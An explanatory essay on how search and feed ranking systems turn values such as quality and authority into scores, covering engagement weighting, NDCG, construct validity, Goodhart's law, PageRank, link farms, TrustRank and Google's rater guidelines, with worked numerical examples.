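# How search and feed rankings turn quality and authority into numbers, and what is lost

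## What it takes to turn a value into a ranking score

Ranking systems are programs that put items in order, such as web pages in answer to a query, posts in a social feed or videos on a home screen. A query can match millions of pages and a phone shows only a handful at a time, so the order determines most of what people read. Designers want that order to reflect *values* such as the quality of a page, the authority of its source or how much a post helps the person who sees it. A computer can only compare numbers and can't measure these values directly, so designers pick a *proxy*, a quantity that they can measure and that they hope rises and falls with the value. Proxies include the number of links to a page, the seconds a visitor spends on it and the grade a paid reader gives it. A proxy never matches its value exactly, and the match tends to get worse once people learn what the system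 measures.

### Scoring and sorting

A ranking system computes one number, the score, for each item and sorts the items from the highest score to the lowest. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages of this process in large recommender systems, which choose items without waiting for a query. Moderation first removes whatever breaks the platform's rules. A rough first pass then picks a few hundred to a few thousand candidates. A model scores each candidate from dozens or hundreds of *signals*, which are measured inputs such as the topic of a post or the reader's past clicks. Many systems then *re-rank* the selected items, comparing them with one another and changing the order so that five posts about one football match do not fill the screen.

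In a feed the score is often a weighted sum of predicted actions:

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the model's estimate of the chance that this reader will take action i on this post, such as liking, replying to or sharing it, and the *weight* wᵢ sets how much that action counts. Suppose post A has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, A scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and B scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, so B ranks first. If the reply weight is cut to 3, A ranks first, 0.23 to 0.17. The ranking therefore depends on someone's judgment of how much a reply is worth, as well as on the model's predictions.

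When Twitter published its code in March 2023, Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, called it a standard engagement-prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use. In the notes to code released on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), the company, now X, still describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

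*Engagement* means the user actions that a platform records, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. This definition does not specify whose value counts or how strong the correlation must be. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these numbers represent attention that they can sell to advertisers.

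### Labels and training

The predictions come from a model that learns from labelled examples. For a feed, the label is usually a record of what a past reader did, such as whether they clicked or replied, or how long they watched. For a search engine, it is often a grade from a *rater*, a person paid to judge results by written guidelines. Labels also come from surveys. Facebook, for example, has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time.

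Each source of labels has a different weakness. Behavioural data is more plentiful than survey answers or raters' judgements by many orders of magnitude, but it only correlates with what people care about. Stray and colleagues give the example of dwell time, the time a reader spends on an item. If older users read more slowly than younger ones, dwell time overstates how satisfied the older users are. Designers can use surveys to ask users directly about what they want to measure, but few people respond and the wording affects their answers. Raters cost money and disagree with each other. A common compromise in industry is to train a model to predict how each user would have answered the survey, and to apply it to everybody. This gives wide coverage, but the predictions only approximate survey answers, which are themselves a proxy for what people care about.

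Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make an *objective* as large as possible. The objective is a formula that compares the model's output with the labels. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) explains why engineers can't simply use a measure of how well the list is ordered. Training shifts the scores a little, checks whether the result improves, and continues in that direction if it does. But a small shift in a score usually doesn't change the order of the list, which changes only when two items swap. Any measure that depends only on the order is therefore flat almost everywhere, and where it is flat, it doesn't show which way to shift the scores.

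So engineers train on a smoother substitute, and improving the substitute can worsen the measure they care about. Burges and colleagues describe a case, which ten results can illustrate. Suppose only the top result matters, but the training formula counts wrongly ordered pairs, in which an irrelevant page ranks above a relevant one. The ranker has put one relevant page first and the other tenth, with eight irrelevant pages between them, so there are eight wrong pairs. If the two relevant pages move to positions two and three, the count falls to two, but the top result is now irrelevant.

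Their remedy, LambdaRank, does not use an explicit smooth formula. After each sort, it assigns every document a push up or down the list. In the version that worked best on their data, the push between two documents was scaled by how much swapping them would change NDCG, a standard score for ranked lists. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, reports that an ensemble of rankers descended from LambdaRank won a track of Yahoo's 2010 ranking challenge. The default ranking objective in XGBoost, a machine-learning library, still uses a training signal derived from NDCG. A system trained this way gets no signal to learn qualities that NDCG doesn't measure.

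### NDCG, the usual mark for a ranking

Normalized discounted cumulative gain compares the order that a system produced with the best order the same grades allow, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) describes it as one of the most common metrics for ranking models. Suppose a search engine shows three pages, and a rater grades them, in the order shown, 3 (excellent), 0 (useless) and 2 (good). Each grade g becomes a gain of 2^g − 1, so that an excellent page is worth more than twice a good one. The formula then divides each gain by a discount, log₂(position + 1), because readers look less at what stands lower down. (That habit, *position bias*, makes its own trouble when clicks serve as labels.)

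| Position | Grade g | Gain 2^g − 1 | Discount log₂(position + 1) | Gain ÷ discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.585 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The last column adds up to 8.5, the discounted cumulative gain (DCG). The ideal order (3, 2, 0) would give 7 + 3/1.585 + 0 = 8.89. NDCG is the ratio of the actual DCG to the ideal one, 8.5 / 8.89, or about 0.96.

That is a high score for a list with a useless page in second place. The worst possible order of these three pages (0, 2, 3) still earns 0.61. The score also depends on the gain formula; using the plain grade as the gain gives the original list 0.94. A single NDCG score therefore means little, and engineers mostly use NDCG to compare systems with each other. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves that the standard version approaches 1 for every ranker, good or bad, as the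 list grows without limit, but that it can still consistently tell different rankers apart.

NDCG is calculated the same way whether or not the grades are right. Suppose the rater mistook the first page, a well-made fraud, for a reliable source. Its proper grade is 0. With the corrected grades 0, 0, 2, the list earns 1.5 out of a possible 3, so its NDCG is 0.50 rather than the 0.96 the engineers would have seen. The formula also has no term for pages that repeat each other or for harm, so a dangerous page and a pointless one both get a gain of zero. Someone also has to supply a grade for every item, and *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that these grades may not be easy to define.

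How finely raters grade also affects how well a metric can distinguish between ranking models. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) compared 14 rerankers, models that reorder a list of candidates, on several public test collections. The metric barely distinguished between them on 45.6% of the queries in NanoBEIR and 30.7% in BRIGHT, meaning that all 14 got full marks, all 14 got zero, or at least half of the pairs of rerankers tied. On the TREC-DL collections, which have graded labels from the US standards institute NIST, the share was 7.0% for 2019 and 5.6% for 2020.

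Dividing by the ideal score causes a subtler problem. When grades are noisy, sorting them to find the ideal order puts items whose grades are too high by chance on top, so the ideal score comes out too high and NDCG too low. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (2026) points out that this doesn't distort comparisons on one fixed dataset, since every system's score is divided by the same ideal. But averaging NDCG over many users or queries can distort comparisons, because their ideal scores differ. Suppose the best possible DCG is 10 for one user and 1 for another. System A achieves 9 and 0.5, and system B achieves 8 and 1. A delivers more in total, 9.5 against 9, but B has the higher average NDCG, 0.90 against 0.70.

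In *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023) prove that normalising DCG can reverse the order of two systems, and they test both metrics on a large recommendation platform. Their version of plain DCG closely tracked the results of live experiments over time. The normalised version (NDCG) did not, although differences between systems had the same direction under both. Their derivation relies on assumptions they call flawed, such as that an item's appeal does not depend on the items next to it. They judge offline metrics against live experiments on real users, but even those measure only the reward that somebody chose to record.

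### Six steps from a value to an order

This arithmetic comes late in the process. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, studied how companies had changed their recommenders to serve a value and found a pattern of three phases. In *identification*, designers notice a bad outcome and settle on a concept for it. In *operationalization*, they choose a concrete procedure for picking out instances of the concept, usually a *classifier*, which is a model trained on labelled examples to predict whether an item has some property. In *adjustment*, they change the system to show more or fewer of those instances.

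Clickbait is an early and well-documented case. Recommenders that ranked by predicted clicks promoted catchy headlines regardless of the content. Yahoo, Facebook and others added dwell time, which is harder to fake. Facebook, Flipboard and others later trained classifiers on clickbait labelled by people, and these worked better than hand-made metrics alone. Platforms can adjust rankings at three points: at training, when engineers add the concept to the objective; at launch, when managers favour releases that do better on it; or at serving, when the system removes or demotes individual items.

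We can divide the path from value to score more finely, into six steps, using the example of a hypothetical news app that aims to show articles worth the reader's time.

1. Somebody picks the value. Problems that nobody in the room has noticed drop out here, and Stray and colleagues warn in the 2021 paper that this favours issues affecting the designers and their social circles.
2. The team writes a definition: clickbait is a headline that promises more than the article delivers. An honest headline on a worthless story now falls outside the project.
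3. They choose a measure, say the share of visits that end within ten seconds. A reader who found the answer at once and left happy looks the same as a reader who felt cheated.
4. A model predicts that share for articles that few people have opened yet. Its errors will tend to be worst where examples are scarce, such as unusual topics.
5. The team sets the weights. Quick exits have to count against clicks and shares at some exchange rate, and any value without a signal of its own gets a weight of zero by default.
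6. The system sorts. A near tie and a landslide now look identical on the screen, and if the model scored each article separately, nobody has asked whether the ten at the top make a sensible set.

The first two steps make up identification, the next two operationalization, and the last two adjustment. Fixing a problem at one step can cause another elsewhere. For example, switching from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure. According to the 2022 paper by Stray and colleagues, teams usually protect against this with numeric guardrails, which limit how much a later change may reverse an earlier gain. When two metrics conflict, the teams negotiate.

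### Construct validity

Social scientists study things they cannot measure directly, such as intelligence and political ideology, so they have long asked whether a measure captures what it stands for. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought social science's vocabulary for this question to computing. The abstract thing is the *construct*, and the procedure that assigns numbers to it is the *operationalization*. A measure is *reliable* if repeating it gives similar results, and it has *construct validity* to the extent that it measures what it is meant to measure.

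Jacobs and Wallach retell an example from American healthcare, which Obermeyer and colleagues analysed. Some programmes offer extra help to patients with complex health problems, and models choose whom to enrol. The models are meant to select patients by need, but many predict cost instead, on the plausible assumption that sicker people cost more. However, cost also depends on whether a person can get care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health. More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this, because the error was predicting cost instead of need.

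Jacobs and Wallach break validity into several aspects, and the cost model fails on at least three. It lacks *content validity* because cost leaves out untreated need, which is part of the construct. It lacks *discriminant validity* because it also picks up a different construct, access to care. It lacks *predictive validity* because it poorly predicts health, which should be related to need. They also warn that *convergent validity*, the agreement of a measure with other measures of the same thing, is worth little if the other measures share the flaw. For example, a match between two click-based quality scores is not real evidence that either one measures quality.

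Quality and helpfulness are also hard to score because people can disagree about what they mean. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is, and they argue that disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes over those ideas. The quality of a news article seems to be contested in the same way. Designers can't find a formula that suits everyone, but they can state which idea of quality they chose. If ranking resembles AI evaluation more broadly, they often don't do even this. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that construct validity has received limited attention in the evaluation of AI systems.

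### Goodhart's law

A measure can be valid when designers test it and fail after they start ranking by it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind this.

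*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because selecting the items with the highest proxy scores favours both good items and items whose measurement error raised their scores. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Spending four minutes on an article rather than one may well mean more interest, but four hours means the reader left the tab open. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality, but selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when other people manipulate the proxy for their own goals because they know the system uses it.

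In the regressional case, suppose the proxy is P = V + E, where V is the item's value and E is an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If an item scores P = 3, the expected value of V is 1.5, because value and error have the same distribution and so each accounts, on average, for half of the score. For other variances, the expected value of V is P × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

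Half the apparent merit of a top item is luck, then, even when nobody cheats. This matters less for a ranking than it might seem. If the errors of all items have the same spread, halving every score doesn't change the order, and the item with the highest proxy is still the best bet. The order can be wrong when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one item scores 3 with error variance 1, and another scores 2 with error variance 0.25, perhaps because many more people have rated it. Their expected values are 1.5 and 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, so the item with the lower score should rank higher. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat because Bayes' rule, the formula behind these numbers, corrects for it.

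The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional Goodhart doesn't feel like anything the original law was about. The objection has force in the example above, where the statistical relationship between P and V never collapses and the items with the highest P just have a lower V than a naive reader expects. But this depends on the normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Where they are common enough, the highest scores go more to items with very large errors than to good items. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the proxy further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

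### What gaming adds

The calculation also assumed that error is independent of everything else. Jacobs and Wallach show how easily that assumption fails, even for height. Errors from a ruler average out, but errors in the heights people report on dating websites don't, because people have a motive to exaggerate. Both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more.

Ranking gives many people a motive to inflate their scores. In the same model, suppose that a random 10% of publishers learn which signals count and add 3 points to their proxy without changing their value. An item that scores 3 may then be honest, with an expected value of 1.5, or gamed, with an expected value of 0 because its value and error sum to 0. A sum of 0 is far more common than a sum of 3, so about half of the items that score 3 are gamed, even though only a tenth of all items are. The expected value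 at that score drops from 1.5 to about 0.73.

The problem is worse at higher scores. Among items that score 6, about 99% are gamed, and the expected value is 1.5, compared with 3 in the model without gaming. In the middle of the range, the order is wrong, with items that score 3.5 now worth slightly less on average (0.71) than items that score 2.5 (0.75). If every publisher added the same 3 points, the order would stay the same and the effort would be wasted. The order changes because some publishers game the score and others don't. The example is mild because it assigns gaming at random, whereas someone with a worthless page has more to gain from learning the trick than someone whose page would have ranked well anyway.

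Campbell's law says that the more a number is used for decisions, the more it attracts corruption. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this, the proxy equals the goal plus some extra quantity X. Outsiders who know this put forward items that are high in X and also serve their own ends, so anyone who selects on the proxy also selects for the outsiders' goal. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the cobra effect, in which the reward itself creates the unwanted behaviour. The name comes from a story, which they doubt is historical, that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began farming cobras to collect the money.

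Bayes' rule could in principle correct for gaming too, if designers knew how many publishers game the score and by how much. But those quantities depend on the scoring rule, and when designers change it to discount one trick, publishers look for another.

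## How PageRank measures authority by links

Publishers write the words on their own pages, so a search engine that ranks by words lets them control its main signal. It can also miss the obvious answer. In *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*, a paper from the late 1990s, Kleinberg noted that over a million pages contained the word "Harvard" and that the university's home page was not the one that used it most. Several of the main search engines did not have the phrase "search engines" on their home pages. Kleinberg suspected that nothing on a page itself could show how authoritative it was. Links looked more promising because other people make them. In his view, someone who links to a page confers some authority on it.

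### From citations to links

Researchers who study scientific literature had already turned endorsements into numbers. Eugene Garfield's impact factor scores a journal by the average number of citations, in a given year, to the papers it published in the previous two years. It counts every citation equally, whereas Pinski and Narin argued that a journal is influential if other influential journals cite it heavily. In their measure, each journal's influence is split among the journals it cites, in proportion to how often it cites each one, and a journal's influence is the total it receives. This definition is circular, but it gives one equation per journal, and the equations can all be satisfied at once.

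Geller found another way to interpret the solution. If a reader opens any journal, picks one of its references at random, moves to the journal cited there, and repeats this forever, each journal's influence is the share of time the reader spends on it.

PageRank applies the same idea to the web. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who later founded Google, developed it with colleagues at Stanford. The abstract of *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) calls a page's importance "inherently subjective" and dependent on the reader's interests, knowledge and attitudes. The paper proposes to measure the human interest and attention that a page receives. PageRank therefore uses links as a proxy for attention, which is itself a proxy for importance.

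### The equation and a four-page web

The PageRank of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum runs over every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on q, N is the number of pages on the web, and d is the *damping factor*, commonly 0.85. (Some papers use d for what is 1 − d here.) PageRank splits each page's score equally among its links, so a link counts for more if it comes from a high-scoring page and for less if that page has many other links.

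We can picture a person surfing the web at random, like Geller's reader. At each step, the surfer follows a random link on the current page with probability 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. PR(p) is the share of time the surfer spends on page p in the long run. Without the jumps, the surfer could get stuck in a group of pages with no links leading out.

In a web of four pages, A links to B and C, B links to C, C links to A, and D links to C. The usual way to solve the equations is to give every page the same score, here 0.25, put these scores into the right-hand side to get new ones, and repeat until they stop changing. In the first round, C gets 0.0375 from random jumps plus 0.85 × (0.125 + 0.25 + 0.25) from A, B and D, for a total of 0.569.

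| Page | Linked from | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.521 | 0.291 | 0.373 |
| B | A | 0.250 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.259 | 0.196 |
| C | A, B, D | 0.250 | 0.569 | 0.298 | 0.413 | 0.394 |
| D | none | 0.250 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The scores swing back and forth at first, but by the twelfth round all are within 0.001 of their final values. A and B have one incoming link each, yet A scores almost twice as much because its link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links only to A. B's link comes from A, which splits its score between two pages.

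### Authority on a topic

PageRank gives each page a single number that doesn't depend on the query. Brin and Page computed it for an index of 24 million pages and used it to order the results of text searches. Kleinberg saw that counting links in this general way would make a hugely popular page such as Yahoo's look like an authority on any query whose words it happened to contain. He also noticed that the strongest authorities on a topic often avoid linking to each other. Honda, for example, has little reason to send visitors to Toyota. He used the term *hubs* for the pages that connect such authorities, such as a hobbyist's list of car makers.

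His method, later known as HITS, therefore gives each page two scores, an authority score x and a hub score y:

x(p) = Σ y(q), over all pages q that link to p

y(p) = Σ x(q), over all pages q that p links to

A good authority has links from good hubs, and a good hub has links to good authorities. The program applies the two equations in turn and rescales the scores after each round so that their squares add up to 1. Kleinberg found that 20 rounds were enough for the list of top pages to stop changing.

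For the four-page web above, Kleinberg's equations give C an authority score of 0.92, B 0.38, and A and D zero. PageRank put A a close second, but in Kleinberg's method A is the best hub and has no authority, because its only incoming link comes from C, which links to none of the pages that the other hubs link to. The methods disagree about A because PageRank passes authority directly from one page to another, while Kleinberg's method measures agreement among hubs.

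The query affects the scores only by determining which pages the equations are applied to. Kleinberg took the top 200 results from a text search engine, AltaVista, and added every page those results linked to, plus up to 50 pages linking to each result. This usually gave between 1,000 and 5,000 pages. A page can be an authority in the set for one query and missing from the set for another.

Counting links within such a set ranked some irrelevant pages highly. For the query "java", the most-linked pages included two good sites about the programming language, but also advertisements for Caribbean holidays and Amazon's bookshop. The five pages with the highest authority scores were all about the language. For "Gates", the top three pages were the site for Bill Gates's book, Microsoft's home page and a Microsoft page about him. Only the book's site had been among AltaVista's 200 results, in 123rd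 place. However, the method favours whichever meaning of a word has the densest cluster of links, so it would have worked badly for someone looking for garden gates.

### What links leave out

Both methods count every link in a page's favor. If a journalist links to a fraudulent clinic to expose it, the link raises the clinic's score just as a recommendation would, because the equations have no negative terms.

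Many links aren't judgements. Kleinberg mentions navigation links within a site and paid advertisements. He dealt with navigation links by deleting links between pages on the same domain. A web designer's credit may also appear at the bottom of every page of a client's site, and for cases like this he suggested counting at most four to eight links from one domain to any one page. This limit doesn't stop a buyer from paying a hundred unrelated sites for one link each.

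Links also reflect who publishes on the web. A specialist who writes for patients or farmers may help thousands of people, but few of those readers have a web page from which to link back. New pages also have few links, because people need time to find them. Page D in the example would score 0.0375 whether it was a neglected expert's work, the best article published yesterday or rubbish.

### Adding a link farm

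D's owner could wait for other people to link to the page, or could create the links. Suppose the owner creates six empty pages, each with a link to D. A set of pages built for this purpose is called a *link farm*. The web now has ten pages, and D's score rises from 0.038 to 0.092, though it still ranks fourth. The owner then replaces D's link to C with links to the six farm pages.

| Page | No farm | Six pages link to D | D also links back to them |
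|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.373 | 0.316 | 0.116 |
| B | 0.196 | 0.149 | 0.064 |
| C | 0.394 | 0.354 | 0.119 |
| D | 0.038 | 0.092 | 0.330 |
| Each farm page | – | 0.015 | 0.062 |

D now comes first, with nearly three times the score of C, although nobody else has linked to it. The random jumps make this possible. Every page on the web gets a few visits from surfers who land there by chance, so six new pages bring in six more shares of these visits. The farm's pages link only to each other, so a surfer who lands on one stays in the farm until the next jump.

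The example exaggerates the effect because the farm makes up most of the web. But on a web of any size, solving the equations for a farm of k pages with no links from outside gives D a score (1 + dk)/(1 + d) times the average. With d = 0.85 and a thousand farm pages, D scores 460 times the average, and a program can generate a thousand pages in moments. This is adversarial Goodhart, as described in the previous section. People had been linking to pages they found useful, but the ranking gave them a reason to link to pages they wanted to promote.

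### Whether link scores find good pages

*Does "authority" Mean Quality?* (Amento, Terveen and Hill, 2000) tested whether link scores pick out good pages. Experts rated 32% of all pages in the dataset as high quality, compared with about 75% of the top five pages by link score and about 55% of the top ten.

*Experiments in Social Data Mining* (Amento, Terveen and colleagues, 2003) gives a longer account of the test. The team took lists of sites from Yahoo's directory on five entertainment subjects: *Babylon 5*, *Buffy*, *The Simpsons*, Smashing Pumpkins and Tori Amos. For each subject, three or four colleagues who considered themselves experts rated about 40 sites from 1 to 7. They saw only the addresses, in random order, and had to visit each site. A site counted as good if most of the experts gave it 5 or more.

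The experts mostly agreed. The correlation between two experts' ratings averaged 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement), ranging from 0.58 for Tori Amos to 0.87 for *Babylon 5*. So fans, at least, had something like a shared idea of quality that the scores could match.

The link measures also agreed with each other. A plain count of linking sites had a rank correlation of 0.96 with Kleinberg's authority score and 0.93 with PageRank. For the plain count, 76% of the top five sites were rated good, compared with 72% for each of the other two. Simply ranking sites by how many pages they contained also gave 72%, and the differences among these measures were not statistically significant. Amento and colleagues guess that a large site is a sign of an author who has put in a lot of effort.

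This is decent evidence that links correlated with quality on the web of around 2000, but weak evidence that PageRank's extra calculations help. The study was a limited test of such calculations. Yahoo's editors had already picked out relevant sites, so there were few popular but irrelevant pages for Kleinberg's method to remove. The crawler visited only the sites on each list, so it counted links from other fan sites, while Google's PageRank uses links from the whole web. The fans also had little reason to cheat. If a search engine had ranked sites by number of pages, publishers would have padded theirs within weeks.

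*Correlation of Expert and Search Engine Rankings* (2008) compared experts' rankings of real-world things with search engines' rankings of the corresponding web pages. It concluded that researchers still had to work out which aspects of quality PageRank and its variants miss.

### Whether search makes popular pages more popular

Ranking pages by links can also affect which pages gain links, because people link to pages they have seen, and they see what a search engine puts at the top. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity*, worried that good new pages would never become popular. They downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared how many links pointed to each of the 7.8 million pages in both copies. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start received more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% received almost none.

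Popular pages would attract more links even if people only browsed, so that alone doesn't show that search engines are responsible. Cho and Roy could not observe a web without search engines, so they modelled one. In their browsing model, visits to a page are proportional to its popularity, meaning the fraction of users who like it. In their search model, people find pages only through one search engine, which orders them by popularity. Data from AltaVista suggested that clicks fall with rank r as r^(−3/2), and a large crawl of the web suggested that rank falls with PageRank x as x^(−3/2). Together these make visits proportional to popularity raised to the power 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. If 90% of users like one page and 10% like another, the first gets 9 times as many visits when people browse and 140 times as many when they search.

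This makes new pages slower to become popular. In the model, a page that everyone would like, but that only one user in 100 million likes at first, takes about 25 units of time to be liked by nearly everybody if people browse. If they search, it takes 1,650, or 66 times as long.

Two years later, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, compared this kind of prediction with traffic data. For 28,164 pages, most of them chosen at random, they took the number of incoming links from Yahoo and the traffic from Alexa, which recorded the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar. If everybody browsed by following links, a page with ten times as many links should get about ten times the traffic. The search model predicted about 63 times the traffic by their estimate, and 178 times with Cho and Roy's exponent. For much of the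 range, they found only about six times the traffic, less than either model predicted.

Fortunato and colleagues' explanation is that people search for specific things. A query about repairing a particular tractor matches few pages, and one of them can come first without being popular on the web as a whole. Cho and Roy had instead assumed a single list of results, with the most popular pages always at the top. When Fortunato and colleagues added the number of matches for real queries to the model, it fitted the traffic data closely.

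The two results conflict less than they seem to. Cho and Roy say that their model describes the pages competing for a single query, such as "XML". A new page about XML could spend years at the bottom of those search results while search engines spread visitors more evenly across thousands of smaller subjects. But the 66-fold delay looks far too high as a forecast for the whole web. Fortunato and colleagues also suggest that search gives new sites a better chance than browsing would. Their data don't establish that, because they measured traffic over one period and did not follow new pages to see whether they gained links. They acknowledge other possible explanations, such as people linking less often to pages that anyone can find with a search.

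### Starting from trusted pages

Link farms get their rank from the surfer's random jumps, so one repair is to change where the surfer jumps. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) proposed this in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, reasoning that good pages seldom link to spam, even though spam pages often link to good ones. People inspect a small number of sites and choose reputable ones as *seeds*. The program then runs PageRank with every random jump leading to a seed. Trust spreads from the seeds along links and weakens at each step.

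If an inspector picks page A as the only seed in the ten-page web above, A scores 0.452, C 0.356 and B 0.192. D and its farm score zero, no matter how many pages the owner adds, because no path of links leads from A to them.

But D would also have scored zero without the farm. TrustRank gives a score of zero both to pages that nobody trusts and to pages that no trusted person has found yet, so new pages and those by neglected experts lose even the small score that plain PageRank gave them.

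The method also depends on trusted sites being careful about their links. Suppose D's owner gets a link to D on page C, perhaps by posting it in a comment section. C now divides its trust between A and D, and D's share circulates inside the farm. D's score rises to 0.271, putting it first again, ahead of A at 0.225. On the real web, a trusted page would usually have more links and pass less trust through each, but spammers could also try to get links on more than one trusted page.

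### PageRank as Google now describes it

Google still uses PageRank, according to court exhibits from the American government's antitrust case against the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes, lists PageRank as one of Google's original signals and a factor that still goes into its quality signals for pages. The department's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) defines it as "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source" and describes it as an input to the wider quality score.

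This is much closer to TrustRank than to the 1998 equation, which did not treat any source as good in advance, but it may differ from TrustRank too. If "distance" means the number of clicks needed to get from a good source to a page, extra links don't add up. A page one click from a good source would score higher than a page three clicks away, even if a thousand sites linked to the second page. The comment-section trick would also work less well, because D would be two clicks from A, further away than B or C, and the farm could not bring it closer. The notes are too brief to establish how Google calculates distance, and they may simplify a more complicated formula.

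The public version of the exhibit has no list of the good sources and no account of whether engineers, paid raters or another program chose them. The choice matters even when every candidate is respectable. In the ten-page web, with C's link to D removed again, A comes first if A is the seed. If the inspector picks B instead, C comes first with 0.384 and A falls to 0.327, although no links have changed. The original version gave every page on the web the same share of the random jumps, which was easy to exploit but did not require anyone at Google to decide whom to trust. A seeded version requires that decision before the first calculation. Publishers can study the links to their own pages, but they can't see how far those pages are from the seeds because Google hasn't published the list.

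## How Google scores page quality

PageRank is only one input to Google's quality score, since links don't show whether an article is original, honest or safe to follow. Google defines quality in a manual for its raters. It uses their grades to measure how well the search engine works and to help train the models that rank pages.

### What raters grade

Google often revises its manual for raters. The *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2019), an edition in the records of a congressional antitrust inquiry, already had a section telling raters to represent the user. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025), the edition of 11 September 2025 has 182 pages and new examples for AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above some results. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines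 adding AI Overview examples* reports that Google called the changes minor. TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), a search-marketing blog post, listed the same edition as current in April 2026.

Raters give two grades, one for page quality and one called Needs Met, which describes how well a result serves one query. Shepard's *Introducing the Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard* says that page quality runs from Lowest to Highest and Needs Met from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. A medical school's page about kidney stones might deserve a page-quality grade of Highest but a Needs Met grade of Fails to Meet for the query "pizza near me". Tucker (2023), writing for Google's search quality team, announced simpler definitions for the Needs Met grades and more advice on forum pages and short videos.

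To grade page quality, a rater works out what the page is for, checks whether it is harmful or deceptive, and judges the effort, originality and skill in its main content. The rater also looks up the reputation of the site and the author. The guidelines group much of this under four headings, abbreviated E-E-A-T:

- *Experience* is first-hand knowledge, such as having used the product under review.
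- *Expertise* is the skill or training that the topic calls for. An electrician has it for house wiring, and a lover of old houses may not.
- *Authoritativeness* is being a source that people turn to on the topic, as a government site is for passport rules.
- *Trust* is whether the page is accurate, honest and safe. It counts most, and an untrustworthy page gets a low grade however expert its author seems.

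Google's standards are stricter for topics it calls "Your Money or Your Life", where bad information could damage someone's health, savings or safety. A post on Google's blog gives the example of a health site backed by a medical institution, with articles by doctors.

Raters can rarely check expertise directly. A rater with a few minutes and no medical training can't tell whether a dosage is right, but can see that the author claims to be a doctor and find praise for the clinic on other sites. The grade therefore measures reputation and apparent expertise, and a publisher can fake the latter.

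Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* reports that the previous edition of the guidelines brought the definitions of Low and Lowest closer to Google's spam policies. A page can now get the Lowest grade because of how its publisher produced it, for example by generating text in bulk and adding nothing.

### The information satisfaction score

Pandu Nayak, Google's vice-president for search, explained under oath how raters' grades become a metric (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24*, 2023). He called the guidelines Google's "product spec" for search and said that about 16,000 raters around the world apply them. Raters grade the results for a sample of queries. Google combines the grades for each query, then combines the queries into one number from 0 to 100, the *information satisfaction* (IS)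 score, which covers relevance and the reliability of sources. Google also tracks page quality separately and sets yearly targets for both metrics.

Google's raters measure Information Satisfaction (IS) without knowing which search engine produced the results, according to a Google submission to Australia's competition regulator quoted in Blind Five Year Old's *What Pandu Nayak Taught Me About SEO*. Raters who knew the search engine might favour its results.

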